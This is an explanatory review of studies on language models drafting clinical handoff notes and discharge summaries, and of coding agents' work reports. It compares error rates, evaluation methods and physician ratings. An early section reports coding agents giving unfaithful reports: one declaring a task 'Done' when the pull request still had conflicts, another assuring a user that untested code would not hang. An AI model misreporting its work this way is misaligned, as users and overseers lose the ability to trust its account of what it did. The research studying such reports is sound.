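# Handoff Notes and Progress Summaries Drafted by Language Models

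## What a handoff note must carry and how it can go wrong

A handoff note is a written account that lets someone else take over unfinished work or care. Hospital staff write one whenever responsibility for a patient changes hands, such as when the patient moves from the emergency department to a ward. When the patient leaves, the hospital sends a discharge summary to the clinicians who take over. The part that narrates the patient's stay is called the hospital course. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that clinicians spend two hours working in the electronic record for every hour with patients, and notes that summaries are often late or never finished.

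Large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, have begun to draft these documents. They also write a newer kind of note when they work as coding agents, carrying out a programming task over many steps by editing files and running commands. The agent then gives its user a work report, which is its own account of what it did and what state the work is in. In both medicine and programming, the receiver is the person or agent who takes over and works from the note, and the record is the material the note summarizes, either a patient's chart or an agent's log of actions and results.

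### What the receiver needs

Kshatri (2026) argues in *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a review of how such transfers fail, that a handoff note must give the patient's condition before treatment as well as after it. In one case, a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reaches the emergency department with low blood pressure. Staff give fluids and antibiotics, and the pressure is normal when the patient arrives on the ward. If the note gives only the current reading, the ward team may think the patient is stable and watch less closely than it should.

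The second scene comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which examined a collection of real programming sessions. A developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change waiting for acceptance into a project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." When the developer looked at the pull request, it still showed conflicts. The agent had uploaded its work to the project's main repository, but the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy.

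Both receivers needed the task state rather than a history of events. The task state is what is currently true of the work, including what is finished, what failed, which decisions stand, what remains and what is at risk. Failed attempts matter because the next person will otherwise repeat them. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through their tasks and gave the files to a successor. They point out that files alone cannot show what the first agent tested, what failed, or why it changed something.

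Each pending item needs a reason, a next step and a named owner. A ward that reads "CT abdomen pending" learns only that a scan exists. Kshatri's stronger version adds that the doctors want to rule out an infected, obstructed kidney, and that the ward should call urology if the scan shows one. Without a named owner, a result can come back and nobody acts on it. Open questions are even easier to lose, because teams tend to treat a provisional diagnosis as settled as it passes between them. Kshatri calls this diagnostic momentum, and gives as one example a patient labelled with "gastritis" when nobody has yet ruled out a heart attack. The receiver also needs instructions for when the patient's condition changes, such as the blood pressure or oxygen level at which to call for intensive care.

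I-PASS, a format that many healthcare organizations use, arranges these needs in five slots. *Tool: I-PASS*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, lists them as illness severity; patient summary; action list with timelines and owners; situation awareness and contingency planning; and a synthesis in which the receiver restates the plan and asks questions. The structured notes that KC and Budathoki designed for coding agents look similar, with fields for changed files, test evidence, uncertainty, the risk that someone will have to undo a change, and what to verify. They have no counterpart to the receiver's synthesis, and someone who reads a note alone, hours later, has no chance to catch a misunderstanding by talking it through.

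### How a model drafts a note, and where errors enter

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for a New York hospital in enough detail to follow it step by step.

1. The program gathers the record. It collected laboratory results, vital signs, orders and the clinicians' free-text notes from the emergency visit. Fixed rules, with no language model involved, copied the measured values into their sections of the template.
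2. It cuts the record to fit the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model in this system, Meta's Llama-2, had a window of 4,096 tokens, so the program ranked notes by type and time, dropped duplicate sentences, and used a smaller model to pick the sentences most likely to belong in a handoff note.
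3. The model summarizes what is left. Llama-2, which the team had trained further on emergency visits from the same hospital, wrote the history, the possible diagnoses, the immediate plans and the events of the visit.

Some research teams dealt with the limit of the context window by leaving long records out of their studies. Williams, Bains and colleagues excluded emergency notes of 3,500 tokens or more. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024), which compared hospital narratives by physicians and GPT-4 Turbo, excluded stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. The results therefore describe shorter cases, which were probably also simpler. Windows have since grown much larger, and *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with room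 for a million tokens. Cutting text to fit now matters less for a hospital stay of a few days, but it still matters for coding agents on long tasks, whose logs can outgrow the window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the agent replaces its earlier history with a summary it writes itself and continues from there.

Some problems in a handoff note begin before the model starts writing. Charts contain conflicting and incorrect entries, as Croxford and colleagues note, and a faithful summary will reproduce them. Hartman and colleagues also observed that physicians' handoff notes often included knowledge absent from the source notes, which no model working from those notes could supply. The same limit applies to an agent that has not yet understood its own situation. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, put agents in 56 game-like worlds with hidden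 rules and had each agent leave a 300-character note for the next. When a rule took several attempts to discover, agents that had made only one attempt never included it in their notes.

Gathering and cutting mainly produce omissions, since whatever a program fails to fetch or throws away cannot appear in the draft. Cutting can also make a true sentence misleading if it keeps a plan but drops the later correction. Summarizing can produce every kind of error and is usually where invented content enters. The emergency study by Williams, Bains and colleagues isolates the summarizing step fairly well, because every note fit whole in the context window, so the model had the full text of each note it summarized.

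### Four kinds of error

An omission is information the receiver needs that is in the record but missing from the note. An inaccuracy is a statement in the note that gets something in the record wrong. A hallucination is a statement in the note with no basis in the record, which some clinical studies call a confabulation. To separate the last two, Williams, Bains and colleagues call an error an inaccuracy if the correct value appears anywhere in the source and a hallucination if it doesn't.

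Emergency physicians in training reviewed summaries of 100 visits to a San Francisco hospital and found many inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. One inaccurate GPT-4 summary reported a negative eye-movement examination as positive. Another presented an interim plan, to wait for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, as the final one, although the doctors had since judged the patient safe to go home. Hallucinations included follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the original note never mentioned. Omissions included a heart murmur, a laceration and a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

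| Summaries with at least one | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Omission | 47% | 50% |
| None of the three | 33% | 10% |

Hospitals and developers have since replaced both models with stronger ones, so the rates are of historical interest. The hallucination rate was also partly due to the research setting. Software had blanked out identifying details in the notes, and in 15 of the 48 hallucinations the researchers catalogued for GPT-4, the model had filled in a blank. Live charts don't have these blanks. Most of the errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7, but in the worst one GPT-4 filled in a blank by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

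These definitions use the full record as the standard, but not every study does. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), which covers instructions for patients going home, measures omissions and hallucinations against a reference text. A true fact from the chart can therefore count as a hallucination if the reference text leaves it out, so rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

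A fourth term, "unfaithful claim", applies to work reports and means a statement that the agent's own record contradicts or does not support. The record contradicts the "Done" in the pull-request case. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging. The plugin hung when the user tried it, but the assurance was already unsupported because the test had never used the real services. Honest reporting is separate from success at the task, since an agent can describe an unfinished job accurately or misdescribe one that it completed.

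### An invented example

Suppose the record of the patient with sepsis holds ten items that the ward needs. Everything in this example is invented.

| Item in the record | In the note? |
| --- | --- |
| Likely diagnosis: sepsis from a urinary infection | yes |
| Pneumonia still possible | no |
| Low blood pressure on arrival | no |
| Normal blood pressure now | yes |
| Antibiotic, and when the nurse gave it | yes |
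| Blood cultures pending | yes |
| Abdominal scan pending | yes |
| Who must act on the scan | no |
| Blood thinner on hold | yes |
| When to call intensive care | no |

The note makes eight statements. Six convey the items marked "yes". A seventh, that the patient came by ambulance, is true but of no use to the ward. The eighth, that urology has booked a follow-up visit, has no basis in the record. Two fractions describe the result:

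Support = supported statements ÷ all statements in the note = 7/8 = 87.5%

Coverage = needed items the note conveys ÷ all needed items = 6/10 = 60%

Deleting the invented appointment raises support to 7/7, or 100%, but leaves coverage at 60%. Every sentence in the note is then true, so a check for false statements would pass it, but the ward still doesn't know that the patient's blood pressure, now normal, was recently low, or at what threshold to call for help. Full coverage isn't enough either, because pasting in the entire record would achieve it. When KC and Budathoki gave successors the first agent's complete log, the opening prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 with notes.

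Coverage also depends on what counts as conveying an item. The note mentions the scan but not the reason for it, so a strict reader might not count the scan as conveyed. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people examine facts that readers could not recover from agents' reports. The most common finding was that the report had mentioned the matter, but in too little detail to answer a question about it.

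### Ways of judging a note

Researchers have judged notes in six main ways, often combining several. Most clinical studies include expert ratings, in which physicians score a note, commonly from 1 to 5, for qualities such as completeness and readability. The scores vary with the rater's background and the precision of the instructions, and few physicians have time to rate notes. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), raters agreed exactly only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality rated, but were within one step of each other far more often.

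Checking a note against the patient's record gives firmer error counts, but it misses mistakes already in the record and counts a doctor's true additions as errors if nobody had charted them. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that such additions may be one reason the physicians in their comparison also appeared to hallucinate. A simple count also gives omitting a heart murmur the same weight as omitting a stroke alert, so some studies add a score for potential harm.

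One common measure of how much a clinician edited a draft before accepting it is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Correcting "positive" to "negative" takes four substitutions, far fewer than rewording a harmless sentence. Light editing may also mean that the clinician overlooked something. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, points out that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

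Word-overlap scores need no clinician once a reference text exists. ROUGE, the best known, measures how many words and word sequences a draft shares with that text. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for studies of medical summaries, warns that such scores can miss a change in clinical meaning. At the New York hospital, the model's notes scored higher on these measures, but the physicians preferred their colleagues' notes. Scores that compare meaning numerically can also mislead. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues tried one and found high similarity even between a GPT-4 Turbo narrative and a physician's narrative about a different patient.

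Another method is to check whether a reader can answer questions from the note alone. Xu and colleagues did this with coding agents' reports, which supported 52.0% of the answers, compared with 92.7% for the full record. However, a model wrote the questions from the agents' logs, so they may favor exact details that a supervisor doesn't need, such as the name of a test script.

The most direct test of a handoff note is whether the receiving agent succeeds. KC and Budathoki had a second agent finish the interrupted task, then ran the project's official tests on the result. Success also depends on the receiving agent's ability, since a strong agent can reconstruct what a poor note left out and a weak one may fail even with a good note. They therefore compared the same receiving agent with and without notes, and counted the steps it took and the text it read.

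## Emergency-to-ward handoff notes at Weill Cornell and NYU Langone

When an emergency department admits a patient, the ward team often learns about the first hours by telephone or in conversation, and written practice varies widely. In April 2023, NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, an 840-bed hospital in New York, began requiring an electronic handoff note with a fixed template for these admissions. Informal reviews three and six months later found the notes uneven in completeness and quality. The policy still gave Hartman and colleagues an unusual opportunity to compare a model's notes directly with physicians' notes for the same patients. Their study, published in December 2024, was an early comparison of this kind.

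### How the Weill Cornell team built its system

The team randomly selected 1,600 visits that ended in admission between April and September 2023, using 1,500 to train the model and 100 to test it. Each visit had a physician's handoff note for the model to imitate, but the notes varied too much in quality to use unedited, so Hartman and three senior emergency physicians spent 200 hours correcting and annotating them. They also removed every mention of race so that the model would not learn to base statements on it.

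In the finished system, fixed rules handled measured values and other stored data, such as medications and radiologists' conclusions. The rules included common blood tests in every note but others, such as magnesium or drug levels, only when the results were abnormal. RoBERTa, a smaller model better suited to sorting text than writing it, picked sentences for Llama-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, which wrote the narrative.

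Because of this design, the results describe the combined system more than the language model. Llama-2 did not have to copy values such as potassium levels, because the rules did that. It was also a modest model, even for 2023. The hospital required patient data to stay on its premises, where the team had a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its data policies also kept the team from testing commercial models on the same visits.

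### Overlap scores favored the model and physicians did not

Hartman and colleagues evaluated the notes by hand and with automatic measures, including ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words that a note shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "patient received intravenous fluids and antibiotics". A draft that reads "patient received intravenous fluids and antihistamines" would share four of the reference's five word pairs and score 0.8, despite naming the wrong drug. A physician's "given IVF, abx" would score 0, even though it gives the correct treatment in ordinary hospital shorthand.

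The model's notes averaged 0.322 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in two-word sequences, against 0.088 for the physicians' notes. They also scored higher on single-word overlap, at 0.494 against 0.251, and by smaller margins on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words numerically.

Three emergency physicians then reviewed the records of 50 of the test patients and rated both notes for each patient on a scale from 1 to 5. The physicians' notes came out ahead on every quality, including these:

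| Mean rating out of 5 | Model | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The usefulness and safety ratings rest on different assumptions. For usefulness, the raters imagined the note as a draft that a physician would edit, and they agreed beforehand that a score of 3 would make it acceptable for that purpose. The model's notes scored at least 3 in 92% of ratings and the physicians' notes in 97%. For safety, the raters imagined the worst case, in which the model's note went to the ward unedited. The published tables give no confidence intervals for the differences between the two kinds of note. Recalculating the model's usefulness score from the published counts gives 3.97 instead of 4.04, though the difference doesn't change the ranking.

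Much of the conflict between the two evaluations comes from the choice of reference. ROUGE and BERTScore compared each note with the corrected version that Hartman and the three physicians had prepared for that patient. Llama-2 had trained on 1,500 notes corrected by the same people, so it had learned to produce text like the references. The physicians on duty had written their notes before any corrected versions existed. The very low ROUGE-2 score of their notes suggests that the correction was closer to rewriting, because a lightly edited note would still share most of its word pairs with the original.

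The reference does not fully explain the model's higher scores, because the model also scored higher on SCALE (0.691 to 0.456), which estimates whether the source notes support a summary and does not use the corrected versions. Hartman and colleagues point out that physicians write concisely and in jargon, which automatic measures penalize. Any true detail that physicians added from memory would also lower their SCALE score. The raters gave the physicians' notes 4.90 for correctness, so the low SCALE score was a poor guide to whether those notes were true.

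### Omissions and faulty logic carried the most risk

The raters also scored the danger each kind of shortcoming posed to the patient, from 1 (life-threatening risk) to 5 (no identified risk). With three raters and 50 patients, each kind of note received 150 ratings in each category. Nobody gave a 1, and most of the 2s went to the model's notes.

| Ratings of 2, out of 150 | Model | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
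| Incompleteness | 13 | 0 |
| Faulty logic | 11 | 0 |
| Knowledge gap | 3 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 0 |
| Overall risk | 11 | 1 |

These counts are of individual ratings. Because three people rated every note, the 13 ratings for incompleteness could have come from as few as five of the 50 notes (10%) or as many as 13 (26%). For faulty logic, the range is four to 11 notes. Hartman and colleagues write that just under one in ten of the model's "performance gaps" could create a significant safety risk, but their denominator includes every rating in which the physician found no risk. Faulty logic was fairly uncommon in these notes but often serious when it occurred. Raters saw some risk from it in 36 of the 150 ratings and put the risk at level 2 in 11 of those.

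The paper reports a "rate of incorrectness" of 9.6% for the model's notes and 2.0% for the physicians' notes. These percentages appear to restate the average correctness rating rather than count wrong statements or faulty notes. Each equals the difference between 5 and the mean correctness score, divided by 5. For the model, that is (5 − 4.52) ÷ 5 = 9.6%.

Raters recorded only five hallucinations, all mild (level 4), whereas Williams and colleagues found at least one in 42% of GPT-4's emergency summaries. Training on corrected notes from the same hospital may have helped, as may using fixed rules for the measured values. The two studies also counted differently. Williams and colleagues recorded any invented statement, including the many that came from blanked-out text, while the Weill Cornell table reports ratings of danger and would leave out a harmless invention, which would score 5.

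### The raters had helped build the system

The three physicians who rated the notes had also designed the rules and helped correct the training notes. Hartman and colleagues describe no blinding, and shorthand would probably have shown which notes physicians had written, even if names had been removed. According to Greg Freeman's news report on the study, Hartman is also chief executive and co-founder of Abstractive Health, the company behind the system.

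These ties would more likely have inclined the raters toward the model than against it, so their preference for the physicians' notes is fairly credible. The reassuring findings, particularly the absence of life-threatening errors, warrant more caution. The sample was also too small to rule out such errors, since finding none in 50 notes is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

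A draft that is worse than a physician's note could still be useful where physicians write no note. Hartman told Freeman that most physicians have considered these notes too time-consuming, and that automatic drafts could make them more common. How much patients would gain depends on whether the two teams still talk, since a mediocre note could help the ward if it supplements a telephone call but could leave the ward worse off if it replaces the call.

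### GPT-4 summaries rated on shift at NYU Langone

A second New York study, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025), took place at NYU Langone Health. Genes, Simon and colleagues had GPT-4 write summaries in the I-PASS format. Emergency clinicians rated the summaries of 50 cases in surveys during their shifts between February and April 2024. The median score for quality and usefulness was 4 out of 5, and clinicians raised safety concerns in three cases (6%).

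The clinicians' comments were most often favorable, with 11 of this kind. In eight others, the clinician disagreed with how the summary described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. Six concerned medications, laboratory results or other essential details missing from the summary. Usefulness scores differed according to whether a specialist had been consulted on the patient.

Disagreements about stability matter because the ward uses that judgment to decide how closely to watch a patient. If a summary omits a laboratory result, the ward can still look it up in the chart. But stability is a clinician's assessment of the whole situation, and a model may have to infer it from notes that never state it. Rating the summaries on shift was an advantage because a clinician who has just seen the patient can tell that "stable" is wrong even if the chart makes it look right, an error that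 a reviewer reading the chart months later may miss.

Genes and colleagues describe no comparison with physicians' own notes, which makes the median of 4 hard to interpret. The Weill Cornell model's notes averaged almost the same for usefulness, and physicians' notes there scored higher. Emergency clinicians would also have been judging whether the summary matched what they already knew, which differs from judging whether a ward doctor could work from it. Genes and colleagues call for later studies to include the receiving clinicians and measure patient outcomes.

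### One-line summaries rated blind in San Francisco

A more recent study from the University of California, San Francisco hid who or what had written each summary and reached the opposite result from Weill Cornell's. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on the "one-liner", a single sentence that gives a patient's relevant history and the reason for the visit. Emergency physicians usually open their notes with it, and it often shapes the later handoff.

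GPT-4o first received the patient's complaint and the titles of up to seven documents from the patient's most recent hospital stay, such as a discharge summary or an imaging report, and chose which ones to read. It then wrote the sentence, with three physicians' one-liners from similar cases as examples. The examples were meant to correct errors seen in early trials without them, when the model presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. Adding them made such errors much rarer but did not eliminate them.

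For 99 visits, 21 emergency physicians compared the model's sentence with the original physician's, shown in random order. The researchers had given GPT-4o a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because inconsistent abbreviations might have revealed which sentence was the model's. Reviewers rated the model's sentences higher for accuracy (4.18 against 3.40), completeness (3.69 against 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 against 3.21). The advantage was smaller when they had to choose between the two. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they chose the model's sentence 56.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 46.4% to 66.7%, so the preference could be due to chance.

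The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage. They wrote their sentences after talking to the patient in the emergency department, but the reviewers checked both the physician's and the model's sentences against notes from the earlier hospital stay, the same notes available to the model. Anything the physician had learned at the bedside could look like an unsupported claim. The researchers removed 12 of the 111 evaluations because the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one in the model's instructions, but smaller differences would have remained. They describe the model's measured advantage as a likely upper limit. Only one reviewer scored each case, and the reviewers varied considerably in strictness.

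GPT-4o was a stronger model than Llama-2 and had an easier format, since a single sentence leaves less room for error than a full note. Those differences and the choice of what counted as the truth may each explain part of the contrast with Weill Cornell. At Weill Cornell, physicians' notes scored lower than the model's when a program checked them against the source notes, but higher when other physicians rated them. In San Francisco, the human reviewers also had to work from the source notes.

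Some mistakes appeared in both the model's and the physicians' notes. One reviewer noticed that the model and the physician had each recorded a history of a blood clot in a vein of the brain for the same patient. Doctors had suspected a clot at first, but the final scan did not appear to show one. Both notes listed a provisional diagnosis as history, as Kshatri's account of diagnostic momentum would predict, and using a model did not prevent the error.

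### Adding what the outgoing worker knows

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier systems, including the one in the Weill Cornell study, generally summarize a single stream of records, although the outgoing worker knows part of what the successor needs. By this argument, a better chart summarizer will not close the whole gap if physicians' notes are valuable partly because they contain knowledge that never reached the chart.

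Their own system turns a computer log and the worker's written report into separate lists of facts. It then matches facts about the same thing, marks contradictions and replaces outdated facts with current ones. Each fact keeps a label showing its source. A language model then writes the handoff and may use only the reconciled list.

Bishop and colleagues tried the system on 13 unfinished tasks from a laboratory exercise in which people worked under time pressure and interruption, then wrote a report for a successor. They scored each handoff by how much searching it would save a reader and how much false information it would pass on. Combining the two sources preserved more useful information than either alone. A language model that simply summarized both sources preserved about as much, but passed on substantially more false information. The exercise involved no patients, and nobody took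 over the tasks, so the reductions in searching are estimates. The nearest equivalent in a hospital would be to ask the emergency physician for a few sentences on what the chart lacks and to show ward staff where those sentences and the chart disagree.

### Nurses as judges in Dallas

The error rates above are for Llama-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. In 2026, surgeons at Children's Health in Dallas introduced an AI tool that summarizes their notes for the nurses who receive children in intensive care after an operation. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reports on a conference talk in which two of the hospital's nurse leaders, Lindsey Patto and Brennan Lewis, presented the results of a test of the tool. Hagland does not name the model it uses.

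The nursing team evaluated 117 summaries on nine qualities, comparing the tool's versions with the surgeons' own. The tool did better on seven. Patto described its summaries as thorough, useful and internally consistent, among other things, but "not always accurate or up-to-date". Those are serious weaknesses in a handoff note, because a well-organized summary that lists a drug the surgeon has since stopped may mislead a nurse more than an untidy but correct one.

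The tool replaces surgeons' abbreviations with plain English. Patto said the expanded text takes longer to read, and that some of the wording makes a nurse stop and wonder whether it is what the surgeon meant. Many abbreviations have several meanings, so expanding one can require a guess. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, a narrowed heart valve or morphine. A nurse who reads "MS" can see that it is ambiguous and ask the surgeon, but can't see the ambiguity once the tool has replaced it with one of those meanings.

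The Dallas evaluation has an advantage over the emergency department studies, because nurses are the people who use these notes to take over care. But Hagland's account gives no scores for the individual qualities and doesn't mention blinding, which would have been difficult because one version is full of abbreviations and the other has none. It also contains no evidence on whether patients fared better.

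The University of Pennsylvania's *Structured Handoff Using Intelligent Framework for Transitions Trial (SHIFT)* is designed to test drafts during real work by randomizing about 90 hospital doctors, half of whom will get a button that drafts the note they leave for a colleague at the end of several days on a ward. Those doctors must review the draft and edit it as needed before sharing it. The main outcome is the time the doctors spend drafting, measured from the software's logs. The receiving doctors' ratings of the notes are an exploratory measure.

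## Discharge summaries compared blind in San Francisco and Groningen

A family doctor or nursing-home physician who receives a discharge summary often has no other record of the stay, and may never learn of an event that the summary leaves out. A ward doctor who doubts a handoff note can open the patient's chart or call the emergency department. Two studies have compared models' and physicians' summaries of the same stays without telling reviewers which were which. In San Francisco, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues had physicians check both versions against the full notes of the stay. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) covered nearly three times as many patients at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, but its raters saw only the finished summaries. Only the San Francisco study could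 therefore show how many errors the summaries contained. Neither study found a significant difference in overall quality.

### How the San Francisco team checked each narrative

The team randomly selected 100 stays of three to six days from the university hospital's general medicine service from 2019 to 2022. GPT-4 Turbo received every note from each stay except those about the discharge, and wrote the history of the illness and the hospital course. Reviewers compared this with the narrative a hospital physician had written at the time.

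Fourteen hospitalists, physicians who specialize in hospital care, looked for errors. For each stay, two of them separately read the notes and listed the errors in both narratives, and an adjudicator merged the duplicates. The reviewers had first practiced on two other stays, after which eight met the study's criteria for retraining, which suggests that such errors are hard to classify consistently. Three primary care physicians and five physicians from nursing facilities, who receive discharge summaries in their work, joined the hospitalists in rating overall quality.

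The 31,000-token limit on notes excluded 4,831 stays that otherwise qualified, about 44%, and left 6,189. The blinding was also imperfect. Some reviewers may have guessed which narratives physicians wrote, because those used more abbreviations and contained more blanks where software had removed identifying details.

### Omissions made up most of the difference

The model's narratives contained more errors than the physicians', but not more of every kind:

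| Mean errors per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 | +0.89 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 | +0.28 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 | +1.09 |

Omissions account for 1.75 of the model's 2.91 errors per narrative on average (about 60%), and for 0.89 of the 1.09 additional errors it made compared with the physicians (about 82%). Removing every hallucination would still have left the model with 2.68 errors per narrative. Reducing its omissions to the physicians' level would have left 2.02, close to the physicians' total. MacKenzie, in *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, reports that omissions were also the most common problem when Stanford doctors used a model's drafts in daily work.

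Physicians' narratives had about as many hallucinations as the model's, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true statements that nobody had charted. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) reports that 81.2% of the 33,522 facts in physicians' summaries of 200 admissions had no identified support in the earlier record. These facts may still be correct, since a physician may be recording a decision from that morning, a conversation with the patient or a new follow-up plan. The study found an average of about 136 unsupported facts per admission, whereas the San Francisco hospitalists found fewer than one hallucination per narrative, so the two methods measure different things. The hospitalists probably accepted many statements as reasonable conclusions from the notes, even where a fact-by-fact search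 would have found no match.

The omission counts may be too low, since omissions are hard to spot. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents a program that searches for omissions in model-written hospital courses. In a blinded review of 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.64 of the program's findings per summary, over three times the 1.75 omissions that the San Francisco reviewers found unaided. The comparison is rough, because the patients were different and one clinician's agreement was enough to confirm an omission, but it suggests that even careful reviewers who have the notes miss many omissions.

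### Equal harm per error, more harm per narrative

The hospitalists scored each error for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience, 2 means extra treatment is needed, 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death. The model's errors averaged 1.35 and the physicians' 1.34. But when the hospitalists scored each narrative as a whole, the model's averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36, a statistically significant difference.

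These results are compatible. The average score per error measures how serious each error is, but the potential harm of a whole narrative also depends on how many errors it contains, since each one could mislead a doctor. In the study, the model's narratives averaged 2.91 errors at 1.35 each, for a total of about 3.9 per narrative, while the physicians' averaged 1.82 errors at 1.34 each, for a total of about 2.4. These totals are only illustrative because the scale was not designed for addition.

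The model's errors and the physicians' had the same average harm score, but the mix of errors differed. Omissions were the most harmful type for both, with a mean score of 1.65 for the model and 1.74 for the physicians. Hallucinations averaged 1.00 for both, and inaccuracies slightly less. The model's errors scored no higher than the physicians' within any type, but its overall average matched theirs because omissions made up a larger share of its errors, 60% against 47%.

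Serious errors were rare in both the model's and the physicians' narratives. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more. All but one, an error by the model, were omissions. Only one narrative, written by the model, scored 4 or more as a whole.

### The preference for physicians' narratives was not clearly zero

Reviewers rated the overall quality of the model's narratives at a mean of 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' at 3.77, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .21). Across 400 reviews, they preferred the physician's narrative 195 times and the model's 143 times, and called 62 a tie, although Williams and colleagues concluded that reviewers preferred the two equally.

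The published test of preference (χ² = 5.2, P = .27) compares the three groups of reviewers with one another, since recalculating it from the counts gives the same result only that way. It shows that hospitalists, primary care physicians and nursing-facility physicians did not differ significantly in their preferences, but it does not test whether reviewers overall favored the physicians. The physicians' lead of 195 to 143 would be statistically significant if all 400 reviews were independent, but they were not, because four reviewers judged each pair. The evidence is therefore best described as a modest lean toward the physicians that may be due to chance.

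Most of the lean came from the hospitalists:

| Reviewers | Quality: model | Quality: physicians | Preferred model | Preferred physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitalists | 3.76 | 4.04 | 64 | 104 |
| Primary care | 3.17 | 3.29 | 28 | 39 |
| Nursing facilities | 3.89 | 3.67 | 51 | 52 |

Hospitalists may like the kind of narrative that hospitalists write, but they were also the only reviewers who checked the narratives against the notes, so they knew what the model had left out. Physicians from nursing facilities, who judged the narratives as readers, rated the model's slightly higher.

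### Why a more concise narrative tends to omit more

Reviewers found the model's narratives more concise than the physicians' (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent (4.16 against 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13). These ratings fit the error counts. Physicians' narratives contain repetition and detail that nobody needs, which can be cut without losing useful information. Shortening them further requires either stating facts in fewer words or judging which facts the next doctor can do without.

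Length alone doesn't determine how much a summary leaves out, though. In the earlier emergency study by Williams, Bains and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a median of about 370 words and GPT-4 only 235, yet slightly more of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries had omissions. In a comparison of one-sentence summaries by Golchini and colleagues, reviewers rated GPT-4o's as more complete than physicians'. Much depends on which facts the writer selects, but some of GPT-4 Turbo's shortfall may have come from writing more briefly than the physicians did. To change that, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues suggest instructing the model to put comprehensiveness first, and accept that the result may be less concise.

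### Similar scores and less trust in Groningen

Mehri and colleagues tested a tool from Epic, which supplies the hospital's record system. The tool works inside that system and sends a patient's notes to GPT-4o, which in this study wrote the hospital course in Dutch. The sample was 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments, all from a single week in April 2025. Eight clinicians took part, and two of them rated each pair from 1 to 5 on three qualities. They also answered yes or no to the question "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

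| | GPT-4o | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness (median, out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (median, out of 15) | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Trusted by both reviewers | 85.3% | 95.5% |
| Trusted by one reviewer | 11.6% | 4.5% |
| Trusted by neither | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mean length in words | 124 | 204 |

As in San Francisco, the model's text was more concise but less complete. The total scores were equal because they give both qualities the same weight, and the model gained about as much on conciseness as it lost on completeness. Completeness matters more to a family doctor, because a missing medication change can lead to a wrong prescription, while an unnecessary sentence takes only a few seconds to read.

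The two versions differed more clearly in the answers on trust than in the total. For 43 of the model's summaries, at least one reviewer declined to trust the summary, compared with 13 of the physicians'. Mehri and colleagues call the difference modest and suggest that reviewers may have recognized the model's style, as clinicians usually could in an earlier study by the same group. The lower completeness scores are a simpler explanation for the distrust, though style may also have played a part.

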